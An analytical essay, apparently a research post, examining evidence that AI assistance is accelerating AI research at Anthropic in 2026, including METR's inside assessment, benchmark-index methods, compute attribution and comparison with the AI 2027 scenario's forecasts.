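The least realistic assumption in these calculations may be that experiment compute stays on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, a researcher uplift of 2.5x with 2.5 times as much experiment compute makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra chips, the same result would require an uplift of 5.3x. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this growth in compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

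Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. This spending is compatible with Tadepalli's argument, but the argument depends on how much the growth of experiment compute sped up, which a single six-month total can't show.

Extra chips can contribute more to faster algorithmic progress than AI does. Kwa gives an example in which compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5x. Algorithmic progress would then be 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI would account for a factor of 2 and the chips for a factor of about 2.5. Only the AI factor would count towards the multiplier that AI 2027 forecasts.

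## Measuring the pace of progress inside a lab

The estimates so far start with how much AI helps researchers and infer the pace of progress from it. A company can instead measure how fast its models are improving, then estimate how much of any speedup AI caused. This avoids having to guess how useful the extra code is or how well people judge their own speed, but models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI's help. Anthropic published several statements about its pace during 2026, and from August to October it let METR examine the evidence inside the company.

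### Anthropic's own statements

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it put the speedup of its overall progress below 2x. It repeated this estimate in an August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true speedup above 2x plausible.

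Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. "At least 1.5x" sets a minimum and "not yet 2x" sets a maximum, so a speedup of 1.8x would fit both, and the two figures don't show that progress had slowed since August.

By November, Anthropic was discussing a formal threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which it commits to safety measures, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

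- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The definition allows this, because expecting a doubling is enough. Cotra had argued four days before the amended filing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

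The August statement compared Anthropic's research with the same research without AI, whereas the threshold compares current overall progress with that of an earlier period. A company could therefore pass 2x on one comparison but not on the other.

### What METR saw

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. The visit lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. It also saw internal metrics for the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR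 did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question.

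Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

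The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates would be especially useful for checking AI 2027, because its multiplier describes algorithmic progress alone and outsiders have only a measure of overall capability. The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, though, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

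### How benchmark scores can show acceleration

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor measure of pace over several years because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and scores barely move at either end however fast the models are improving. An index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty so that some are always in the useful middle range.

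Indexes of this kind usually assume an S-shaped relationship between a model's capability and its score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Because many models take the same benchmarks, the results put a 2024 model and a 2026 model on one scale, even if the newer model has solved everything the older one was tested on.

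To look for acceleration, one plots each model's C against its date and compares the slope before and after a chosen point. METR chose October 2025 and started the earlier period in March 2024. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which redraws METR's graph with Claude's help, puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the index was previously rising by about 15 points a year.

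| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| AECI, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2x |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The 2x judgement also depends on evidence that METR could not publish, so not all of AECI's weaknesses apply to it, but outsiders can examine only AECI.

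The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1x to 2.9x comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Suppose a company's models score 50% on a benchmark one year, 80% the next and 97% the year after. With the S-shaped formula above, the second year's gain in capability is about 1.5 times the first year's. If the difficulty of the tasks instead follows a bell curve, the second gain is only 1.2 times the first. The two assumptions differ most about the last few tasks on a benchmark, because the S-shaped formula treats solving them as a larger step. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly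 saturated, so more of the recent evidence comes from this unreliable end of the scale. METR staff who test public models report a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

### Tuning, one-off jumps and slow baselines

Companies can raise benchmark scores by training models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, without making the models much more useful for anything else. This makes progress seem to accelerate more than it has only if companies do it more than they used to. If it inflated every year's gain by a fifth, the ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one would stay the same.

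METR considers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were and so overstated the improvement since then, in which case 1.4x would be closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that adding the other companies' scores distorts the comparison, and 1.9x would be the better estimate for Anthropic.

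A one-off jump can also look like a faster pace. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year, and one year the company also introduces a larger class of model that adds another 14. The index rises 29 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, but the underlying pace hasn't changed and the next year's rise will be 15 points again. Anthropic's Mythos models could be such a case, because they belong to a larger class than the earlier Opus models.

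Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could support the argument that there was a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. But scores for unreleased models continued to rise steeply, which is evidence against this. Including the most recent ones raised the estimate to 1.9x, from about 1.7x in the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by the date most Anthropic employees got access to them.

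dprkay found that the data, including the unreleased models, also fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a smaller acceleration, with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, the graph contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of baseline. METR notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. If Anthropic's usual pace had been 20 index points a year instead of 15, a recent rise of 29 points a year would be an acceleration of 1.45x.

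This is also a reason to doubt that METR's figure shows Anthropic crossing its threshold on observed progress. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, whereas METR's baseline covers March 2024 to October 2025 and includes the slow stretch, which would make the acceleration look larger. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, which would have raised METR's baseline and made the acceleration look smaller. The available figures don't show which effect is larger. Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had crossed the threshold is reasonable if one accepts METR's overall judgement of 2x, but AECI alone can't confirm it.

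### METR's review of the August risk report

On the same day as its assessment, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's public August report. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in that report, but with less confidence than before because its best tests had saturated.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97x acceleration. Brinsa recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

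The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so an accurate summary would have been that Anthropic couldn't tell whether it had passed 2x. Anthropic came close to admitting this in the private version. The public statement was true of its central estimate, but readers couldn't know how close that estimate was to the limit.

METR had criticized the February report mainly for its weak evidence, and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen no other evidence. By August, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a real acceleration, but questioned how Anthropic had described its size.

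### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that guess, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's additional help. METR considers the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the share.

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the pace first rose in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Its reasons for the second judgement are redacted.

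In the published interviews, one researcher told METR that staff now test far more ideas with AI's help, including experiments they would once have skipped because the coding alone needed a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. METR treated the 12x speedup that staff reported in October as very loose evidence because it came from emoji votes in Slack polls. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so mainly by helping people do research.

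#### A late version of OpenAI's speedup

The most serious rival explanation does not involve help from AI agents. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), posted after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist compares Anthropic's public scores on the Epoch index with OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new level. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, and the pattern since looks similar to OpenAI's, although the data are sparse.

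Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were still too weak in 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's doubling a year later shouldn't have the same cause. Both companies would have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on each attempt. Each company has doubled its pace once, and Anthropic is now ahead because it started from a slightly faster pace. If AI agents had added a second acceleration to the first, one might expect the industry's pace to have doubled twice, which it has not.

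This account fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models drove the acceleration across the industry. It also explains why Anthropic looked slow before late 2025, when it had not yet sped up but OpenAI had. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule the account out, because a company can shift compute between stages of training without increasing the total any faster.

Much of this is compatible with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the pace was still high a year later. If gains from a new training method fade as researchers use up the easy improvements, something else must have kept Anthropic's pace up, most obviously help from AI. But OpenAI kept its faster pace after 2024, when its agents can't have helped much at first. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, so it was well placed to test this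 explanation, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. That is a reason to take its 80% figure seriously, though outsiders can't check how well it dealt with the OpenAI comparison.

If reinforcement learning caused a single doubling, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level. If AI's help is the cause and the models keep getting more useful, the pace should keep rising. The AECI estimate rose from 1.7x to 1.9x, which fits the second explanation, but the increase is much too small to be strong evidence, given an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

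#### Extra chips for experiments

Tadepalli accepts that AI has made researchers more productive, but argues that METR gave AI some of the credit that belongs to chips. The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each chip used for experiments then becomes more valuable, because there are more ideas waiting for a test. If extra chips cost the same as earlier ones, the company gets the most for its money by increasing experiment compute K times as well:

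P = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%, measured in logarithms so that the two shares add up. If the same split applies to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of Anthropic's acceleration and compute for 36%. METR had already attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, mentions an Anthropic researcher who told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute in the coming year. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can acquire more.

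Barlark reports that Tadepalli also identified the weakest assumption, which is that extra chips cost no more than earlier ones. Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers, so each further chip probably costs more than the last. It would then buy fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. In a simple version of the model, suppose the cost of an additional chip is proportional to C^θ, where C is the growth in experiment compute. The company's best choice of C, and AI's share of the gain from labour and compute together, are:

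C = K^(0.55 ÷ (0.55 + θ))

AI's share = (0.55 + θ) ÷ (1 + θ)

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip with each doubling of compute | Growth in compute if researchers become 4x as productive | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8x | 62.5% | 50% |
| 41% | 2.1x | 70% | 56% |
| 100% | 1.6x | 77.5% | 62% |
| 138% | 1.5x | 80% | 64% |

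The last column again assumes that 20% of the acceleration has other causes. Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half therefore holds only if the cost of an extra chip rises by less than about 15% with each doubling, which seems hard for a company competing for scarce chips to achieve. AI's share of the joint gain reaches 80% only if the cost more than doubles each time, close to the roughly 2.5x that Barlark gives from Tadepalli's post. According to Barlark's summary, the share would stay below 75% even at a fourfold rise if labour and compute are poor substitutes.

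Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that Anthropic was slow enough in moving chips to its researchers for AI to supply 80% of the joint gain. Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, even though it constantly has to decide how to use its chips. A larger exponent for labour would also support METR's case. But if AI companies spend on research staff and research compute in proportion to what each contributes, the exponent for labour should be lower than Greenblatt's, because they spend less on staff.

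Total spending is consistent with Tadepalli's argument but can't confirm it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes chips that serve customers, and steady fourfold growth would not show that experiment compute had risen above its earlier trend.

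METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the acceleration from those chips was an indirect effect of AI. In that sense, AI could have caused 80% of the acceleration even if only 44% would have happened without the extra chips. Tadepalli's version is more useful for predicting what a limit on research compute would achieve, and Tadepalli argues that it supports such limits. It is also closer to AI 2027's multiplier, which leaves out extra chips.

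### Evidence from other labs

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Outsiders can plot the public Epoch index for OpenAI or Google DeepMind in the same way, and nostalgebraist's comparison shows this can be informative. But public scores leave out unreleased models, and the best evidence against a one-off jump at Anthropic came from those models. A company that uses a strong model internally for months before releasing it, or never releases it, will appear to progress more slowly than it does.

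The causes are even harder to identify from outside. You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year, somewhat slower than Anthropic's, but this total also includes chips for customers. Nobody could use it to separate the effect of AI's help from the effect of extra compute for experiments.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track and publish more about how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their compute. The paper includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, which the company plans to let several outside organisations monitor from within. A single snapshot can't show acceleration, but regular figures on experiment compute would allow a direct test of Tadepalli's argument, and the same figures from OpenAI would show whether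 its researchers had also received extra chips as its agents improved.

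## Setting the scenario's multipliers beside the measurements

The AI Futures Project has graded AI 2027 against events twice. In February 2026 it put real progress at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August at about 75%. Each grade averages many kinds of prediction, and the speedup of AI research scored far below the rest both times. Mowshowitz, writing in November after METR's inside study of Anthropic, judged instead that reality was several months ahead of the story.

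### How a pace score works

A pace score of 0.5x means that reality is moving half as fast as the story. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. The leading company in the story was worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. The rise took two to three months in the story and six to seven in reality, so the score should be between about 0.3x and 0.5x. Lifland puts it at 44%.

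In February, the AI Futures Project found that some of the scenario's predictions had been much closer to reality than others. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

METR's 80% time horizon is the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Whether it was growing as fast as forecast depends on the baseline. It was growing at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's date, but at only 0.66x the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

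The result also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The group preferred the category averages because it considers computing power less central than what the models can do. That seems right, but we can't learn much about the research multiplier from either kind of average, because the multiplier is only one of several items.

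### The 17% score for research speedup

The research speedup scored 17% in February, and people have read that number in at least three ways. One critic took it to mean that AI's help was only 17% as large as predicted. Lifland replied that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a score of 83%. Kokotajlo, replying at about the same time, treated 17% as a very low score and explained why.

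Kokotajlo's reading fits the published grading. The group described research speedup as behind pace, but a score of 83% would have put it ahead of the 65% average. The group also wrote that its estimate for the end of 2025 was similar to its original estimate for the start of the story. That is consistent with a pace of 0.17x, which over nine months amounts to only about a month and a half of the story's progress.

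The score was so low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025, the starting point, but still graded progress from the original estimate. It made the change after METR's first trial, published three months after the scenario, found that AI slowed developers down.

As an invented example, suppose the scenario's multiplier rose from 1.10x in April 2025 to 1.22x in December, while the real one rose from 1.00x to 1.12x. Both gained 0.12, so the real multiplier grew as fast as predicted. But it ended only 0.02 above the scenario's starting value, which is 17% of the predicted gain.

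In this example, real progress is seven and a half months behind the scenario, and the delay isn't growing. If the delay stayed the same until the end of 2026, the score would rise from 17% to 64%, because seven and a half months is a much smaller part of 21 months than of nine. A rising score on this item is therefore weak evidence that the delay is shrinking. Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that 17% makes the forecast of growth look worse than it was. But the level also matters, because the scenario's feedback loop depends on how much AI is helping at the time.

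### The August grade and the revised forecasts

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which items it included and how it averaged them. Its overall estimate was about 75%. Research speedup was again well below the other items, for the same reason as before.

The rise from 65% to 75% could reflect changes in the group's method rather than faster progress relative to the scenario. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was far off, and the late-2025 compute predictions. It also began making separate estimates of the research speedup from public models and from companies' internal models.

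Some of the events the story set in mid-2026 had not happened. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies had not secured themselves against insiders and sophisticated criminal groups. The story's gap of about six months between the best Chinese and American models looked about right, since the real gap was around seven months.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed too. Its main milestone is now the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which AI 2027 places in March 2027. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote the update, explained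 that time horizons were doubling faster than the pair had thought. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. The August forecasts were slightly earlier still.

By August the group preferred to forecast from coding uplift. In the simplest version, the gain from AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate until it is large enough for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for the automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

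The doubling time is the weakest of these numbers. Speedups reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from a median of 1.25x in September 2025 to a geometric mean of 4x in April 2026, which implies a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further, partly to defer to Lifland and Greenblatt. But the two surveys had different respondents and used different averages, so even the two-month estimate is doubtful.

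Forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people guessed the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for the full version.

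These estimates are well below the scenario's multipliers. If coding is half the job, the labour exponent is Greenblatt's 0.55 and chips are fixed, a coding uplift of 2x gives a multiplier of about 1.2x. Greenblatt had also privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for all AI research labour, which gives about 1.3x. The scenario's multiplier in the summer of 2026 is about 1.7x. So in August, the forecasters' own numbers implied that AI was providing less than half the gain they had written into the scenario.

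### Early 2025

The same conversion can put the other measurements on the story's scale. The story's starting value is Jurkovic's guess. All the multipliers in the table are relative to research without AI.

| Evidence for early 2025 | What people measured or reported | As a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's starting point | | About 1.1x (1.03x to 1.3x) |
| METR's first trial | 0.84x coding speed (0.72x to 0.98x) | 0.95x (0.91x to 0.99x) |
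| The same developers' own estimate | 1.25x coding speed | 1.06x |
| METR's survey, recalled a year later | 1.3x value | 1.16x |

The only measured figure is below 1x, but it comes from maintainers of old open-source projects, and the other two figures are based on people's impressions. A true multiplier between 1.0x and 1.1x fits this evidence best. The forecasters' starting multiplier was probably a little too high, as they now believe, but by at most about a tenth of the pace of research.

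### Early 2026

The story's multiplier for early 2026 is 1.5x, again compared with no AI.

| Evidence for early 2026 | What people measured or reported | As a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | | 1.5x |
| METR's second trial, new developers | 1.04x coding speed (0.92x to 1.18x) | 1.01x (0.98x to 1.05x) |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22x coding speed (0.92x to 1.61x) | 1.06x (0.98x to 1.14x) |
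| AI Futures Project's estimate | As useful as 1.8 times as many engineers | 1.08x |
| Greenblatt's estimate for Opus 4.5 | 1.3x researcher uplift | 1.16x |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4x to 2x value | 1.2x to 1.46x |
| Anthropic's survey of 16 staff | Median 2x productivity | 1.21x if coding only, 1.46x if the whole job |
| Merged code at Anthropic | 5.8 times as much per person | 1.37x to 1.62x |

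Only the count of merged code reaches 1.5x, and only before correcting for wordiness. The trial figures are probably too low because some tasks were withheld, and the survey figures are probably too high. In February, Amodei said coding models gave a total speedup of 15% to 20%, which falls between the trial and survey figures. If he meant the pace of Anthropic's research, his figure needs little conversion to compare with the scenario's multipliers.

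About 1.2x seems a reasonable central estimate, with a plausible range of 1.05x to 1.5x. At 1.2x, AI was providing perhaps two fifths of the gain in the scenario. Even with a labour exponent of 0.7, Greenblatt's 1.3x researcher uplift gives only 1.2x, and the exponent would have to be above 1 to reach the scenario's 1.5x.

### Late 2026

AI 2027 has a multiplier of 1.9x for the end of 2026. METR judged in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The two numbers are close, but they measure different quantities. The 1.9x is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to what it would be at the same moment without AI. METR's 2x is the speed of all progress, whatever its cause, relative to that earlier period.

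Comparing METR's figure with the scenario's multipliers requires removing the contribution of training compute. As in Cotra's calculation, a doubling of overall progress means algorithms are improving 3 times as fast as before if they normally account for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two thirds.

Excluding causes other than AI lowers the multiplier further. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which implies that without AI's additional help, the overall pace would be 1.2 times the old one. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they would contribute 0.7 to that pace, compared with 1.5 to the current one, so the multiplier is 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or 2.1x. If they normally account for two thirds, it is 1.9x.

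| What the figure compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall progress, now and in the earlier period | 2x |
| Algorithmic progress, now and in the earlier period | 2.5x to 3x |
| Algorithmic progress now, with and without AI's additional help | 1.9x to 2.1x |
| The same, giving AI no credit for extra experiment chips | 1.4x to 1.7x |

The last row replaces METR's 80% with the 44% to 64% that remains attributable to AI under Tadepalli's argument about extra chips. If Tadepalli is right about what happened at Anthropic, this row is the closest match to AI 2027's multiplier, which is defined with chips held fixed.

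The real multiplier is higher than these figures for two other reasons. AI was already helping researchers in METR's earlier period, and if that help was worth 1.05x, then 1.9x to 2.1x becomes about 2.0x to 2.25x. Research also has diminishing returns, and correcting for them could raise the multiplier a lot unless METR's guess about the pace without AI already allows for them.

Comparing METR's 2x with the story's 1.9x therefore requires adjustments in both directions. Removing training compute raises METR's figure, while removing other causes and extra chips lowers it. On METR's own attribution, these adjustments nearly cancel, so the two figures do roughly match, though partly by luck. The same adjustments, without the one for chips, turn METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x into multipliers of about 1.3x to 2.8x.

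Estimates that start from researchers' output are lower. Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.5x for the spring gives a multiplier of 1.66x. Rush is more sceptical and estimates an uplift of 1.6x, which gives 1.3x. The informal 12x from Anthropic's staff would give 3.9x, almost exactly the story's value for March 2027, but it is very loose evidence. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under 2x. Like the story's multipliers, it is relative to research without AI, and if it refers to research alone, it is slightly above the story's 1.7x for that summer.

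Putting the three dates together:

| Date | AI 2027 | Measurements after conversion | Baseline of the main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 1.1x | 1.0x to 1.1x | The same tasks without AI |
| Early 2026 | 1.5x | About 1.2x (1.05x to 1.5x) | The same work without AI |
| October 2026 | About 1.8x, on the way to 1.9x | 1.4x to 2.1x, and less certain than that looks | Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |

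On these figures, the real multiplier grew faster during 2026 than the scenario's did, but some of that growth comes from the change of method. METR's benchmark evidence covers the whole year from October 2025, including the months when trials and surveys pointed to about 1.2x. If METR had studied Anthropic from the inside in February, it might well have found a larger acceleration than the trials and surveys suggested. METR does think that AI's share of the acceleration grew during the year, which supports a real increase, but its reasons are redacted.

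### Behind schedule, on schedule or ahead

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), estimated that real progress was about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025. Its main evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified by late September, close to the scenario's 85%. It also credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August, whereas the AI Futures Project counted 74.5%, probably because companies publish scores for more than one test setup. The choice of setup can determine whether the forecast looks nearly right or badly wrong. The benchmark measures how well models fix bugs, and a model can improve at that without speeding up research much.

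The AI Futures Project's view that the research speedup was behind schedule is well supported for early 2026. The evidence from that time points to a smaller gain than the one in the scenario, although much of it has known biases in one direction or the other. The view is less certain for the autumn. The August grading came three months before METR published its assessment, and Kokotajlo based his 2x figure for coding uplift on trials, surveys and other researchers' opinions, all of which were less direct evidence of a leading lab's pace than METR later had.

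Mowshowitz reads METR's result as several months ahead of AI 2027. This can be correct if algorithmic progress at Anthropic was three times as fast as before and AI caused all of the speedup. Anthropic would then have reached the scenario's January 2027 multiplier of 3x by October, about three months early. But METR attributes only 80% of the speedup to AI, which lowers the multiplier to around 2x. The scenario reaches 2x at about the turn of the year, so Anthropic would be two or three months early at most, and Tadepalli's adjustment for chips would put it behind the scenario.

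Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd that fits the scenario's schedule more closely. Todd extended Anthropic's internal figures on how much research AI does, and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. In AI 2027, the AI does most of the research by June 2027 and is better at it than any human by September. On Todd's dates, the first milestone would arrive on schedule and the second perhaps a few months late. His dates could be too late if progress speeds up further, or too early if the last tasks are much harder to automate.

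Converting a multiplier into months ahead or behind exaggerates some errors and understates others, because the story's multiplier rises unevenly. It takes most of 2026 to go from 1.5x to 1.9x, then jumps to 3x in January 2027. A true value of 1.4x in October would put reality at least eight months behind the story, while 2.8x would put it only about three months ahead. Both values fall within METR's uncertainty range. The central estimates are closer to the story than either value, so "roughly on schedule" is the best short description for October 2026. If we apply the multiplier's definition strictly and hold the supply of chips fixed, "slightly behind" is at least as likely as "slightly ahead".

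In February, the AI Futures Project expected that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The scenario's next multipliers should be easier to tell apart. If training compute and causes other than AI keep contributing what they do now, a 3x multiplier would mean that Anthropic's overall progress was 2.6 to 2.9 times as fast as in METR's earlier period. The scenario's 4x multiplier for March 2027 would mean 3.3 to 3.8 times as fast, compared with about 2 times in METR's assessment.
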